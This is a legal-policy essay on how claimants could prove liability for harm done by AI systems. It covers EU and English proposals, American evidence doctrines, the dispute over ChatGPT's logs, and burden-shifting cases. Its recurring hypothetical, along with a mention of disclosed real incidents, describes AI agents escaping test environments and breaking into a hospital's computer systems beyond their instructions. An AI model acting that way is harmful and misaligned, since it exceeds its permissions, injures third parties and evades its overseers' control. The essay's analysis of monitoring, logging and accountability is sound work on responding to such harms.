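The proposal would have let a court order disclosure of evidence about an AI system that the AI Act classes as high-risk, even before the claimant sued, if the claimant had a plausible case and had already tried to get the evidence. If a defendant in a suit disobeyed such an order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care.

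The other part concerned the link between the defendant's fault and the system's behaviour. The claimant would have had to prove a breach of a duty meant to prevent the damage that occurred, and that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused that damage. If it was also reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the system's behaviour, the court would have presumed that it did. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove.

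Under the proposal, if the hospital group had proved that the developor carelessly left its test environment connected to the internet, it would not have had to trace how that mistake led to the agent's actions. It would still have had to show that this developer's agent caused the shutdown. The disclosure rule might not have applied, because it covered only high-risk systems, and that category depends largely on what a system is for. The proposal also left in place national limits on recovering purely financial losses. It would have helped the group modestly, but it was withdrawn, so the group has only whatever national negligence law provides.

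### The English proposal

The United Kingdom is no longer bound by EU directives, and its Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the old European model. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation on replacing parts of the Act. The provisional proposals, listed in its *Product liability*, would extend the Act to software and AI systems and introduce "a rebuttable presumption of defect and a risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to send its final recommendations to Parliament in late 2027.

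The proposal was made because strict liability has not made claims as easy as Parliament hoped. The few reported cases suggest that claimants struggle to prove defect and causation in complex technical disputes. Mondaq's *Hufford Samsung a Hidden Gem for Product Liability Claimants* describes two cases from 2000, one about a ruptured breast implant, that seemed to require the claimant to identify the precise defect. Critics thought this made a strict liability claim too much like a negligence claim. The Court of Appeal was more generous to claimants in the later case of *Ide*.

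English courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so a presumption that required the claimant to show that a defect was more likely than not would change very little. To be useful, a presumption has to apply on weaker evidence. This is easier to defend if the loss is shared, because the developer then does not have to pay in full on a claim that is probably false.

Under the simplest form of risk-sharing, the defendant pays the loss multiplied by the probability that it is responsible. If the patient's loss is £1 million and the probability is 0.4, the developer pays £400,000. Under the ordinary rule it pays nothing, which has a 0.4 chance of being wrong by £1 million, so the expected error is £400,000. Under the sharing rule, the patient is underpaid by £600,000 if the developer was responsible, and the developer overpays by £400,000 if it was not. The expected error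 is therefore higher, at £480,000 (0.4 × £600,000 + 0.6 × £400,000).

Sharing therefore misallocates slightly more money on average, but it has an advantage when the same developer faces many such claims. If 100 patients each have a 0.4 chance of being right, the developer pays nothing under the ordinary rule, even though it probably injured about 40 of them. Under the sharing rule it pays £40 million, roughly the harm it did. This matters for frontier models because one hidden flaw could injure many people who each have weak evidence.

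The word "exceptional" could be a problem because it suggests a comparison with other cases, whereas Europe's test is whether proof is excessively difficult for the claimant. If nearly every claim about an AI model involves an opaque system, a developer could argue that opacity is normal for this kind of product. Parliament could prevent this argument by specifying that difficulties common to all AI claims can still be exceptional.

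### American inferences from accidents

American courts have long used similar reasoning in negligence cases, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). A jury may infer negligence if an accident is of a kind that ordinarily doesn't happen without it and the defendant controlled whatever caused it. In 1944 the California Supreme Court applied the doctrine to an exploding bottle, the same example the European Union later chose. A Coca-Cola bottle had broken in the hand of Gladys Escola, a waitress. The bottler no longer controlled the bottle, but Escola won because the evidence suggested that nobody had damaged it after delivery.

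In most states, *res ipsa* permits only an inference. California treats it as a presumption, but of the weaker kind that affects only the burden of producing evidence.

The doctrine fits cases where an agent escaped from the developer's own test, because the developer controlled both the agent and the test environment. The patient would argue that agents do not ordinarily reach real hospitals unless somebody was careless with the network settings. If a customer was running the agent, the control requirement is harder to meet. If even careful developers cannot reliably prevent their agents from going rogue, the accident is not strong evidence of negligence.

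The malfunction doctrine applies the same idea to defects. Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law published by the American Law Institute in 1998, includes the doctrine. A jury may infer that a product was defective when it was sold, without proof of a specific defect, if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. One of the *Restatement*'s examples is a nearly new blender that shatters while its owner is making a milkshake.

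Claims often fail to meet the condition about other causes. In *Speller v. Sears* (2003), a family blamed a fatal house fire on their refrigerator's wiring, while the defendants said it began as a grease fire on the stove. New York's highest court let the case go to trial because the family's experts had offered evidence that ruled out the stove. The patient in the hospital case would have to rule out that a criminal had instructed the model, and perhaps that a customer had removed its safeguards. Without the record of the run, an expert would have little evidence for ruling out either.

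Hiller and Sewell (2025), in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, propose a rule that avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require an accident. Courts would presume a malfunction when an advanced AI system is opaque and someone uses it to make consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor could rebut the presumption by explaining how the system reached its decision. Hiller and Sewell apply the rule to a current lawsuit over hiring software, in which the claimants allege that an apparently neutral system disadvantages a protected group.

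Hiller and Sewell's presumption works better for hiring than for hospitals. A rejected applicant can point to a decision that somebody used the system to make, and statistics may show that the system treats groups differently. The presumption would probably not apply to the patient's claim, because nobody used the agent to make a decision about the patient.

The presumption is also weak in its own field, because every opaque system that makes consequential decisions meets its conditions, including the ones that work well. Meeting them is therefore little evidence that a particular system malfunctioned. The Supreme Court struck down Georgia's railroad presumption for a similar reason. Hiller and Sewell can answer that opaque AI is prone to bias, and that fairness also justifies asking the party with the information to explain itself. The second answer seems better, but it supports a duty to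 explain more directly than it supports a presumption of malfunction.

### Does a general-purpose model have a baseline?

All the rules that depend on a malfunction face the objection that nobody can recognise one without knowing how the product is supposed to behave. That is easy to know for a blender but harder for a frontier model, which writes poems, gives medical information and operates computers, and whose output varies even when the request stays the same. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University makes the related point that AI products have "behavior" where traditional products have static conditions, and that the law has standards of behaviour for people and companies but not for products.

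Exploding bottles are also a poor guide here because copies of a model are identical. A bottle that explodes is obviously defective because it differs from the millions that don't. If a model gives dangerous advice once in ten million conversations, there is no faulty copy to compare with good ones, and the advice may simply reflect the error rate of a model that is as safe as anyone knows how to make.

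European law partly addresses this problem because its test for defects concerns safety, not fitness for use. According to the directive's preamble, the public is entitled to expect developers to design software to prevent hazardous behaviour, and a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm. A court can therefore identify a baseline for proper behaviour without deciding what a model is for. If a user asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet and it breaks into a hospital's computer systems, its behaviour is improper on any reasonable view, because it has gone beyond its instructions and done something that would be a crime if a person did it.

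The objection is much stronger for advice. In the suit over ChatGPT's alleged advice on epilepsy medication, a court would need experts to decide what a safe answer would have been, and would have to decide whether to compare the chatbot with a pharmacist, a search engine or another chatbot. The family might well win, but the defect would not be obvious, because establishing it would take several experts.

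A defect is also hard to show when a criminal misuses a model. A model that helps an attacker has followed its instructions, so the claimant must argue that it should have refused. No model refuses every cleverly disguised request, but outsiders can send the same requests to competing models and compare the results. If the model complied much more often than its competitors, that would be evidence of a defect, though not conclusive, because the directive does not treat a product as defective merely because a better one exists.

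Developers' own documents could also supply a baseline. If a developer promises in a system card that an agent will stay within its user's permissions, a claimant can hold the developer to that promise. Developers may respond by promising less, but European law limits this tactic because a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong. A legislature could also specify the conduct it means to cover, such as entering a computer system without the owner's permission, so that courts do not have to work out what "malfunction" means for a product that can do so many different things.

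## Drawing inferences from withheld, destroyed or missing evidence

Under the European directive, a manufacturer that fails to disclose evidence faces a presumption that its product was defective. The idea is that a company would normally disclose evidence that helped its case, so a refusal suggests that the evidence would hurt it. This inference is weaker when the company might have other reasons for withholding the evidence.

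### Why silence can be informative

The economists Grossman and Milgrom worked out the logic separately. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) both consider a seller who knows how good its product is and can prove it to buyers, but doesn't have to.

Suppose five developers have each tested how often their safeguards stop an agent from escaping a test environment, and the results are 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. If all five stay silent, a court that knows only this range will assume the average, 50%, for each. The developer with 90% therefore gains by disclosing its result. The average of the other four is 40%, so the developer with 70% gains by disclosing too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the developer with 10% is silent, and the court can then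 infer its result.

Unravelling stops early if disclosure harms the developer. Suppose disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and each developer would accept being underrated by up to 25 points to protect them. The first two developers still disclose. The third has a result of 50%, and the average of those still silent is 30%, so disclosure would gain it only 20 points and it stays silent. The court then rates all three silent developers at 30%, which underrates the best of them and overrates the worst.

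Unravelling also fails if the court cannot tell whether the evidence exists, as Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Suppose disclosure is free again, but each developer has only a 50% chance of having run the test. The developers with 10% and 30% can now stay silent, because the court cannot distinguish them from those that never tested. The court's best estimate for a silent developer is (0.5 × 50 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.1 × 10) ÷ 0.7, or about 41%, which is higher than either developer's actual figure. A developer with a bad result therefore benefits from any doubt about whether it ran the test.

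### How far silence should move a court

A judge in the hospital case can use the same reasoning to decide how much weight to give the developer's refusal. Suppose the judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer's safeguards were defective. Suppose also that 80% of developers with defective safeguards would withhold their files, compared with 20% of the others. Of 100 such developers, 30 have defective safeguards, and 24 of those withhold their files. Of the other 70, 14 withhold theirs. So 24 of the 38 developers that withhold their files have defective safeguards, and the probability rises from 30% to 63%.

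Now suppose that 60% of the developers with sound safeguards also withhold, because they want to protect trade secrets. That adds 42 developers, so the probability is 24 out of 66, or 36%, which is barely changed by the withholding. With these figures, withholding raises the probability above 50% only if fewer than about 34% of developers with sound safeguards would also withhold.

A judge should offer to keep the files confidential before drawing an adverse inference from a developer's refusal to produce them. The offer can reduce the share of refusals that have an innocent explanation, because a developer that still refuses can no longer cite confidentiality, its best innocent explanation.

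The starting probability matters as well. If it were 5% instead of 30%, the more favourable withholding rates (80% and 20%) would raise it only to 17%. An adverse inference can strengthen a claim that already has some support, but it adds little to the case of a claimant who has picked a developer almost at random.

### The American rules on lost and withheld evidence

American courts can penalise a party for losing evidence only if the party had a duty to keep it. The duty begins when the party knows, or should know, that the evidence may be relevant to a lawsuit. The party must then suspend routine deletion, which lawyers call a litigation hold. Destroying or losing evidence in breach of this duty is called spoliation.

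A developer should start preserving its records as soon as it finds evidence of the hospital break-in in them. If it has noticed nothing, it may have no duty to preserve them until somebody warns it, so the hospital's lawyers should write within days to every developer that might plausibly be involved and list the logs, model versions and network settings they want kept.

If a developer disobeys a court's disclosure order, Rule 37(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge treat a disputed fact as established, forbid the developer to contest it, exclude some of the developer's evidence, or enter judgment against the developer. The rule does not require an intent to hide anything, but federal courts in New York consider how wilful the disobedience was, how long it lasted, whether a milder sanction would work, and whether the developer had fair warning.

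Rule 37(e) applies when a party loses electronic data it should have kept for litigation because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and the data cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure that harm, such as letting the claimants tell the jury about the deletion. The judge may presume that the lost data were unfavourable, or tell jurors that they may or must presume this, only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the data.

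This requirement dates from 2015. In *Residential Funding* (2002), the federal appeals court that covers New York had allowed adverse inferences when a party lost evidence through mere negligence, reasoning that the party at fault should bear the risk that the evidence was harmful. The 2015 rule's drafters thought that carelessly lost data could just as easily have helped the party that lost it. The same court applied the new standard in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), a case about missing Taser footage, and held that even gross negligence is not enough.

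The drafters correctly reasoned that if careless developers lose favorable and unfavorable files at the same rate, the loss is no evidence of what the files contained. But the older rule also gave companies a reason to be careful, and the new one removes much of that incentive for electronic data, which make up nearly all model internals. Claimants in federal court can partly restore it by obtaining a preservation order early, because breaching the order may bring the case under Rule 37(b), which doesn't require intent. State courts have their own spoliation rules, some of which are less demanding.

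None of this helps if the developer deleted the evidence before it had a duty to preserve it. Suppose the developer erases its logs after 30 days, has noticed nothing unusual, and first hears from the hospital after three months. It will have deleted the best evidence in the case without committing spoliation.

### How often courts impose sanctions

Motions for sanctions over lost evidence are rare. In *Motions for Sanctions Based Upon Spoliation of Evidence in Civil Cases*, a study for the federal courts' research agency, Lee (2011) examined 131,992 cases filed in 19 federal districts in 2007 and 2008. Only 209 contained such a motion, about one in 630, and judges granted fewer than half of the motions.

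*Sanctions for E-Discovery Violations* (Willoughby, Jones and Antine, 2010) found a much higher success rate. In the written federal opinions it collected on requests for sanctions over electronic evidence, courts had imposed sanctions in 230 of 401 cases (57%). Judges are more likely to write an opinion when the misconduct is serious, so Lee's search of court dockets gives a better idea of a typical claimant's chances.

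Both studies predate the 2015 rule, which made the most severe sanctions harder to get. They also can't include claimants who never learned that evidence was missing. A victim of an AI agent is especially likely to be in that position, since only the developer may know what it logged.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other news organisations have joined the litigation. One of their main aims is to show how often ChatGPT reproduces their work, and the best evidence is in its output logs, which record users' conversations.

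The Times asked OpenAI to keep this material in January 2024. According to the News Plaintiffs' (2026) sanctions motion, filed on 9 July, OpenAI then deleted billions of consumer conversations and made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy, but the court refused to narrow it (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*). The general duty to keep new conversations ended that autumn.

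The two sides also fought over access to the remaining evidence. OpenAI set up a secure "sandbox" where the claimants' lawyers could search its training data. In November 2024, the programs and search results on one of the sandbox's machines disappeared. Cen and colleagues report that the Times blamed OpenAI's engineers and said it had spent more than 150 hours on the searches, while OpenAI blamed improper use of the sandbox.

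The news organisations asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from the output logs and accepted 20 million. OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample. It filed formal objections to the orders to produce it (OpenAI, 2025), which District Judge Sidney Stein rejected in January 2026. By then OpenAI had produced a version with more than 19 billion redactions, which Wang called "unusable". It produced a more readable version a week before fact discovery ended. Over a million of the chosen conversations no longer existed, and OpenAI had substituted others.

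In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs but put off deciding a request for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). An OpenAI representative testified again the following month. The news organisations say this testimony revealed that OpenAI had been able to search its logs all along, and that by June 2023 it had a set of 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. Much of the testimony is blacked out in the public copy of the motion.

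In their motion, the claimants ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, to find that the logs show "substantial and systematic" use and reproduction of their articles, and to instruct jurors that this finding binds them. They rely mainly on Rule 37(b) and the milder part of Rule 37(e), but also argue that OpenAI intended to deprive them of the evidence. OpenAI replied in August that the claimants wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It also described its conduct as routine for heavily contested litigation, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

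The sanctions motion was apparently still undecided in late November 2026. The wider case had become political by then. In September, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's position on copyright, and Fischer (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 17 November that Democratic lawmakers were asking whether outside companies had influenced the brief.

The allegations support inferences of different strengths. If OpenAI deleted conversations because users asked it to, it would have deleted them whether or not they contained Times articles, so the deletions are weak evidence of what the conversations contained. Concealing an ability to search its logs would be more suspicious, because a company that had searched them and found almost no copying would have good reason to reveal the result. Barring OpenAI from using the altered sample would be proportionate to the harm the substitutions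 caused. A binding finding of systematic copying is harder to justify while the claimants have tens of millions of other conversations to search.

The New York Times has spent more than $28 million on litigation against AI companies, including a separate suit against Perplexity (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). Few injured people could afford litigation on this scale, and an adverse inference that takes two years of motions to obtain is of little use to a hospital patient with one injury. A legislature could make the inference cheaper to obtain by setting in advance the consequence of failing to produce evidence, and two American models show how this might work.

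### Adverse facts in trade law

The US Commerce Department sets extra duties on imports that foreign companies sell at unfairly low prices. To calculate these duties, it needs the companies' sales and cost records, which it cannot subpoena. The Tariff Act therefore lets it use other information in place of missing records, in two steps.

If a company withholds information, misses a deadline or supplies figures that the US Department of Commerce cannot verify, Commerce may use the "facts otherwise available". If the company also failed to cooperate "to the best of its ability", Commerce may choose the available facts least favourable to it, which lawyers call "adverse facts available". In *Nippon Steel* (2003), a federal appeals court held that Commerce may do this even if the company did not intend to conceal anything. A company must make its maximum effort, and careless record keeping does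 not excuse a failure to do so.

In the hospital case, a court could use the same method if the developer withheld its containment tests. Suppose developers of comparable models have published results in which agents escaped in 1%, 3% and 6% of trials. The court would assume an escape rate of 6% for the developer that withheld its tests. This is more disciplined than asking a jury to imagine what the withheld files contain, because the number comes from real evidence and the developer can predict it.

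An adverse figure can be wrong. The US Commerce Department gave an Italian pasta maker, De Cecco, a duty of 46.67%, taken from its American competitors' complaint. The courts rejected the figure as discredited, and De Cecco ended up with 21.34%. The appeals court said in 2000 that an adverse rate should be a reasonable estimate of the true one, with some increase to deter non-cooperation. Congress loosened this standard in 2015, so Commerce no longer has to estimate what the rate would have been if the company had cooperated. That may be tolerable for import duties, but a court deciding whether someone caused a death should stay closer to the earlier standard.

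The method also requires a known respondent and a question with a numerical answer, so it suits a regulator investigating a developer's safety tests better than a patient trying to find out whose agent attacked the hospital.

### The TRAIN Act

A bill now before Congress addresses an earlier stage, when claimants only suspect a developer. According to the summary in Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025), copyright owners have no reliable way to confirm whether AI companies trained models on their work.

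The U.S. House version of the *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025) would let the owner of a work ask the clerk of a federal district court for a subpoena to a developer. The owner would need only a good-faith belief, set out in a sworn declaration, that the developer had used the work. If the papers were in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena. The developer would then have to hand over copies of the owner's works used in training, or records that identify them with certainty. The owner would have to keep these confidential, and a court could penalise requests made in bad faith.

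If the developer failed to comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work. The developer could still argue that the copying was fair use, so the presumption would not establish infringement.

The bill avoids the Catch-22 that Cen and colleagues describe, since an owner doesn't need evidence of copying to obtain such evidence. The presumption also fits the missing proof, because training records would show whether the developer copied the work. But the bill doesn't specify how strong the presumption is, so the weak kind under Rule 301 would presumably apply. It also doesn't require developers to keep training records. A developer that had kept none could argue that it had complied by saying so, which would recreate Dye's problem.

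The bill has made little progress. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed both versions as "introduced" in May 2026, and *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) still described it as a proposal on 26 November. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

A similar subpoena would help the hospital patient more than most of the rules discussed so far. The patient could send the hospital's network traces to every plausible developer and ask for matching logs. Searching for one network address over nine days takes little effort and reveals little confidential information, so a developer with nothing to hide would have little reason to refuse. If three of four suspects searched and found no match, the fourth's silence would be strong evidence that its agent was responsible, provided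 the list of suspects was complete.

### Evidence that nobody created

An adverse inference normally concerns evidence that exists or once did. Sometimes the defendant's carelessness meant that there was never any evidence at all.

In June 1961 Morris Haft and his five-year-old son Mark drowned in a motel pool in Palm Springs. Another guest had seen them playing in the water, and more than half an hour later found them at the bottom of the deep end. Nobody saw what happened in between. California law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or put up a sign warning that there was none, and it had done neither. The jury still found for the motel, which argued on appeal that the family had not proved that the motel's negligence caused the deaths.

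In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel*, Tobriner (1970), writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court, gave the motel the burden of persuasion on causation after two people drowned. A lifeguard's main job is to rescue people, but an attentive one also witnesses accidents. By failing to provide one, the motel had increased the danger and deprived the family of a witness. If the family still had to prove exactly how the two had drowned, the motel would benefit from a gap it had created in the evidence.

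The family needed more than the missing lifeguard to shift the burden to the motel. They had proved that the motel was negligent and that the available facts strongly suggested a competent lifeguard would have prevented the deaths. The court ordered a new trial so that the motel could try to meet its new burden.

In a later California case, *Galanek v. Wismar* (1999), the court extended the reasoning to lost evidence. A woman sued her lawyer for malpractice because he had let her car be destroyed while handling her claim that it was defective. The court shifted the burden on causation to the lawyer because his negligence had made her original claim impossible to prove. Plaintiff Magazine's *My dog ate your evidence*, written for lawyers who represent injured people, argues that the same reasoning could apply when a shop erases its surveillance video.

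*Haft* applies most naturally to a developer that ran an agent without live monitoring. A monitor that watches the agent's commands can stop an attack and also record it, much as a lifeguard can rescue a swimmer or describe the drowning. The case is weaker against a developer that failed to keep logs nobody would have read, because this made the claim harder to prove but did not make the injury more likely.

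A court should draw an adverse inference from missing logs only if the developer had a duty to keep them. If developers are free not to keep logs, careful and careless ones alike may choose not to, so the absence of logs does not distinguish between them. Penalising developers for missing logs anyway would encourage them to store every private conversation in case somebody sued. Once the law requires specific records, a developer without them has at least broken that rule, and a court can reasonably ask what else it neglected.

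Without a duty to preserve records, routine deletion can make a decision impossible to review. Cen and colleagues describe a Canadian immigration case about Chinook, software that puts visa applicants' information into spreadsheets for officials. The immigration department deleted the spreadsheets every day, so the applicant could not examine what the officer had seen. The court found that the officer had made the decision freely and that other records about the software were irrelevant.

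### What a developer should have to keep

Other dangerous industries already keep detailed records. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites aviation, where developers must document safety-critical software throughout its life so that regulators can trace each requirement through to testing. The paper also warns that formal compliance can coexist with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts, as it did in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. It recommends recording which risks a company accepted and why, as well as the tests it passed.

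The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years. Six months is too short for the logs. Anthropic found its January 2026 break-in only in August, and it would have had nothing to find if it had deleted its transcripts after six months. Many American states allow two or three years to bring a personal injury claim, and the new European directive bars most claims after ten. A workable rule for frontier models might therefore look like this:

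| Record | What it should contain | How long to keep it | What it would help to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' outside connections | Time, destination, model version, and the account or test that launched the agent | Three years | Which model was involved |
| Agent runs in the developer's own tests | Instructions, commands, outputs and monitoring alerts | Three years | What the agent did, and whether anyone told it to |
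| Agent runs for customers | The same | One year; three if a safety system flagged the run | The same |
| Test environments and safeguards | Every change to the settings, with the date and the person who approved it | Ten years | Whether the developer took reasonable care |
| Safety tests and warnings | All results, including unpublished ones, and the reasons for accepting known risks | Ten years after the model's withdrawal | What the developer knew |
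| The model itself | Weights and safeguards, in a form that experts can run again | Three years after withdrawal | Whether the behaviour recurs |

Any developer that learns of a possible injury would have to keep the relevant records until the claim ended or the deadline for bringing it passed.

The first row matters most to the hospital claimants and intrudes least on privacy. A developer could search a list of network connections for the hospital's address without opening anyone's conversations, which would avoid much of the argument over ChatGPT's logs. The table leaves out ordinary chats that involve no outside action. Keeping those chats would help families like those suing OpenAI, but the families often have the transcripts already, and storing billions of private conversations for years is itself dangerous. Old weights also need strong security, because a thief could use a withdrawn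 model as easily as a current one.

The duty to keep logs should fall on whoever runs the agent. A developer that releases its model's weights for download cannot log how others use the model, but it can still keep its safety tests and the weights.

The developer could address Dye's problem by sending an outside custodian a daily hash of its logs. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any alteration to the file changes the code. The custodian would learn nothing about the contents, but a court could later check that the logs had existed and that the developer had produced them unaltered.

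A statute would also have to specify what happens when records are missing. The drafters of Rule 37(e) warned that a separate legal duty to keep information does not necessarily create a duty to keep it for litigation, so a developer could break the logging law and still avoid an adverse inference. A state legislature could prevent this by following *Haft* and writing the consequence as a presumption, which would keep its effect in federal court under Rule 302. The legislature should tie each presumption to the fact that the missing record would have proved. If the connection logs are missing and other evidence points to the developer's model, the court should presume that its agent entered the hospital's network, but not that the developer trained the model carelessly, because the logs would not have shown that.

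## Moving the burden of proof to the developer

A court can decline to draw an adverse inference, and a presumption of Thayer's kind disappears once the developer calls one plausible witness. A shifted burden of proof is harder to escape, because the developer has to persuade the court and loses the issue if nobody can establish what happened. Courts have shifted the burden only occasionally, usually on a single issue and after the claimant has proved nearly everything else.

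### An unconscious patient and two hunters

In 1939 Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed in a California hospital and woke with a sharp pain between his neck and right shoulder. The shoulder muscles later wasted and became paralysed. He had been unconscious, so he couldn't say which of the doctors and nurses had injured him or how, and the trial judge dismissed his case. The California Supreme Court revived it in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), holding that everyone who had controlled his body, or the equipment that might have injured him, had to meet an inference of negligence by explaining what they had done.

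Ybarra still had to show that the injury happened while he was in the defendants' care and that such injuries do not ordinarily happen without negligence. Formally, the defendants took on only a duty to explain the injury, which is lighter than the burden of persuasion. In practice, they lost when they could not identify the cause. At the retrial, the doctors and nurses testified that they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury, but the judge found against them, and an appeal court upheld the decision in 1949.

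Ybarra knew who had been in the room, while the hospital claimants do not know which agent attacked. Four rival developers also could not have watched one another as members of a surgical team could. The rule fits better once the claimants have identified the agent and need to find out whether the developer, a testing firm or a customer failed to safeguard it.

*Summers v. Tice* (1948) shifted the burden of persuasion itself to the defendants. Summers was hunting quail with two men, Tice and Simonson. Both men fired at a bird that had flown between them and Summers, and pellets hit him in the eye and lip. They had used the same kind of gun and the same size of shot, so nobody could tell whose pellets they were. Each man had a 0.5 chance of being responsible, so under the ordinary rule Summers would have lost to both, although one of them had certainly shot him. The California Supreme Court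 made each man prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole loss.

Summers had already proved that both hunters were careless towards him and that one of them had hit him. The court shifted the burden of proof to the hunters only on specific causation. A developer whose agent never went near the hospital is more like a hunter in another county, even if its containment was poor. The rule would suit a case in which two developers' agents both broke into the hospital's network and nobody could tell which one shut it down.

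### Product design and poultry vaccine

*Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) moved the burden of proof to the manufacturer on whether a product's design was defective. Ray Barker was standing in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on a building site. When the load began to shift, he jumped off and was hit by falling lumber. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising legs and other safety equipment, but the jury found for the manufacturer.

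The California Supreme Court ordered a new trial and held that once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury weighs how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and that design's cost and drawbacks. Tobriner, who had also written *Haft*, observed that the manufacturer usually has the technical evidence on these questions. He treated the shift as one based on public policy under section 605 of the Evidence Code, so the manufacturer has to persuade the jury, and merely producing a witness is not enough.

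Suppose the hospital claimants prove that the agent belonged to the developer and that it escaped because the developer had not restricted its network access. The restriction would have cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $400 million shutdown by one percentage point, an expected saving of $4 million, so the developer loses. It also loses if it does not know how much the restriction would have reduced the risk, whereas under the ordinary rule the claimants would have lost for lack of that evidence.

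Barker's claim was easier to begin than one against an AI developer, because everyone knew which loader he had been driving. Only a few other states have adopted the burden-shifting rule from his case. Most require the claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

Germany shifted the burden of proof on a different issue, the manufacturer's fault. In 1963 a vet vaccinated a farmer's chickens against fowl pest, and within days the disease broke out and killed more than 4,000 of them. Tests found active virus in some bottles from the same batch. German law at the time required proof of fault, and the farmer could not see how the factory had worked. In 1968 the Federal Court of Justice held that the manufacturer had to prove it was not at fault. The farmer still had to prove that the vaccine was defective when it left the manufacturer's control and that the defect had killed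 the birds.

The same court went further in 1988, after a returnable lemonade bottle exploded and injured a child. Nobody could show whether the bottle had been cracked before it left the plant. The court held that a bottler must inspect such bottles and secure the results, and that if it does not, it must prove that the defect arose later. Similarly, a developer that could not show how it had checked an agent's restrictions before a run would have to prove that they were working when the run began.

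### When nobody can identify the maker

All these claimants knew whose conduct or product was in question, or had narrowed it down to people already in court. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone then prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell blamed it for the tumour she developed as an adult. But about 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and she could not find out which had made her mother's pills.

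In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the company responsible might not have been among those Sindell had sued, so the California Supreme Court did not apply the *Summers* rule and devised another. If Sindell sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken, each had to prove that it could not have made the pills her mother took. A company that failed to prove this would pay a percentage of her damages equal to its market share. Sindell still had to prove that DES had caused her illness and that the makers were legally at fault for selling it. In 1988 the court confirmed that each company pays only its own share, so the claimant bears the shares of any companies missing from the case.

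Suppose the hospital's traces fit the agents of three developers, which account for 50%, 30% and 20% of agent traffic. None can show that its agent was elsewhere. The developers then split the group's $400 million loss in proportion to their traffic, paying $200 million, $120 million and $80 million.

This division is accurate only if every run is equally likely to end in a break-in. DES pills were nearly interchangeable, but AI agents have different safeguards, so a small developer with weak ones may cause more break-ins than a large developer with strong ones. If *s* is a developer's share of traffic and *r* is its rate of break-ins per run, the chance that it was responsible is its *s* × *r* divided by the sum of *s* × *r* for all three developers. The table uses invented rates.

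| Developer | Share of traffic | Pays by traffic | Break-ins per 10 million runs | Chance it was responsible | Pays by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $200 million | 1 | 16% | $65 million |
| B | 30% | $120 million | 2 | 19% | $77 million |
| C | 20% | $80 million | 10 | 65% | $258 million |

Under the traffic rule, C pays less than a third of what it should, and A pays about three times too much. C also has little reason to improve, because preventing a $400 million shutdown that nobody could have traced saves it only $80 million. Similarly, Ohio's Supreme Court refused in 1987 to apply market-share liability to asbestos because different asbestos products carried different risks.

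Traffic figures also leave out some of the most relevant agents. Developers' own test runs, which produced the break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July, are not part of any commercial market, and there is no reliable count of agents running on downloaded models. A court could use traffic as a starting point and let each developer prove that its break-in rate was lower. Developers with good test results would then have a reason to disclose them, though a test may not predict how often an agent breaks into real systems.

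The more useful part of *Sindell* is the chance for each defendant to clear itself. DES makers often could not do so decades later, but a developer with connection logs can search them for the hospital's address. If A and B clear themselves and C still pays only its original 20%, C is better off staying silent even if it knows that its agent was responsible. If the court instead recalculates the shares among the developers still under suspicion, C pays the full $400 million. Recalculating makes sense when a developer has proved that it was not involved, since somebody else must have been. It makes less sense when a developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, because that developer may be the one responsible.

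### Processes hidden in a factory

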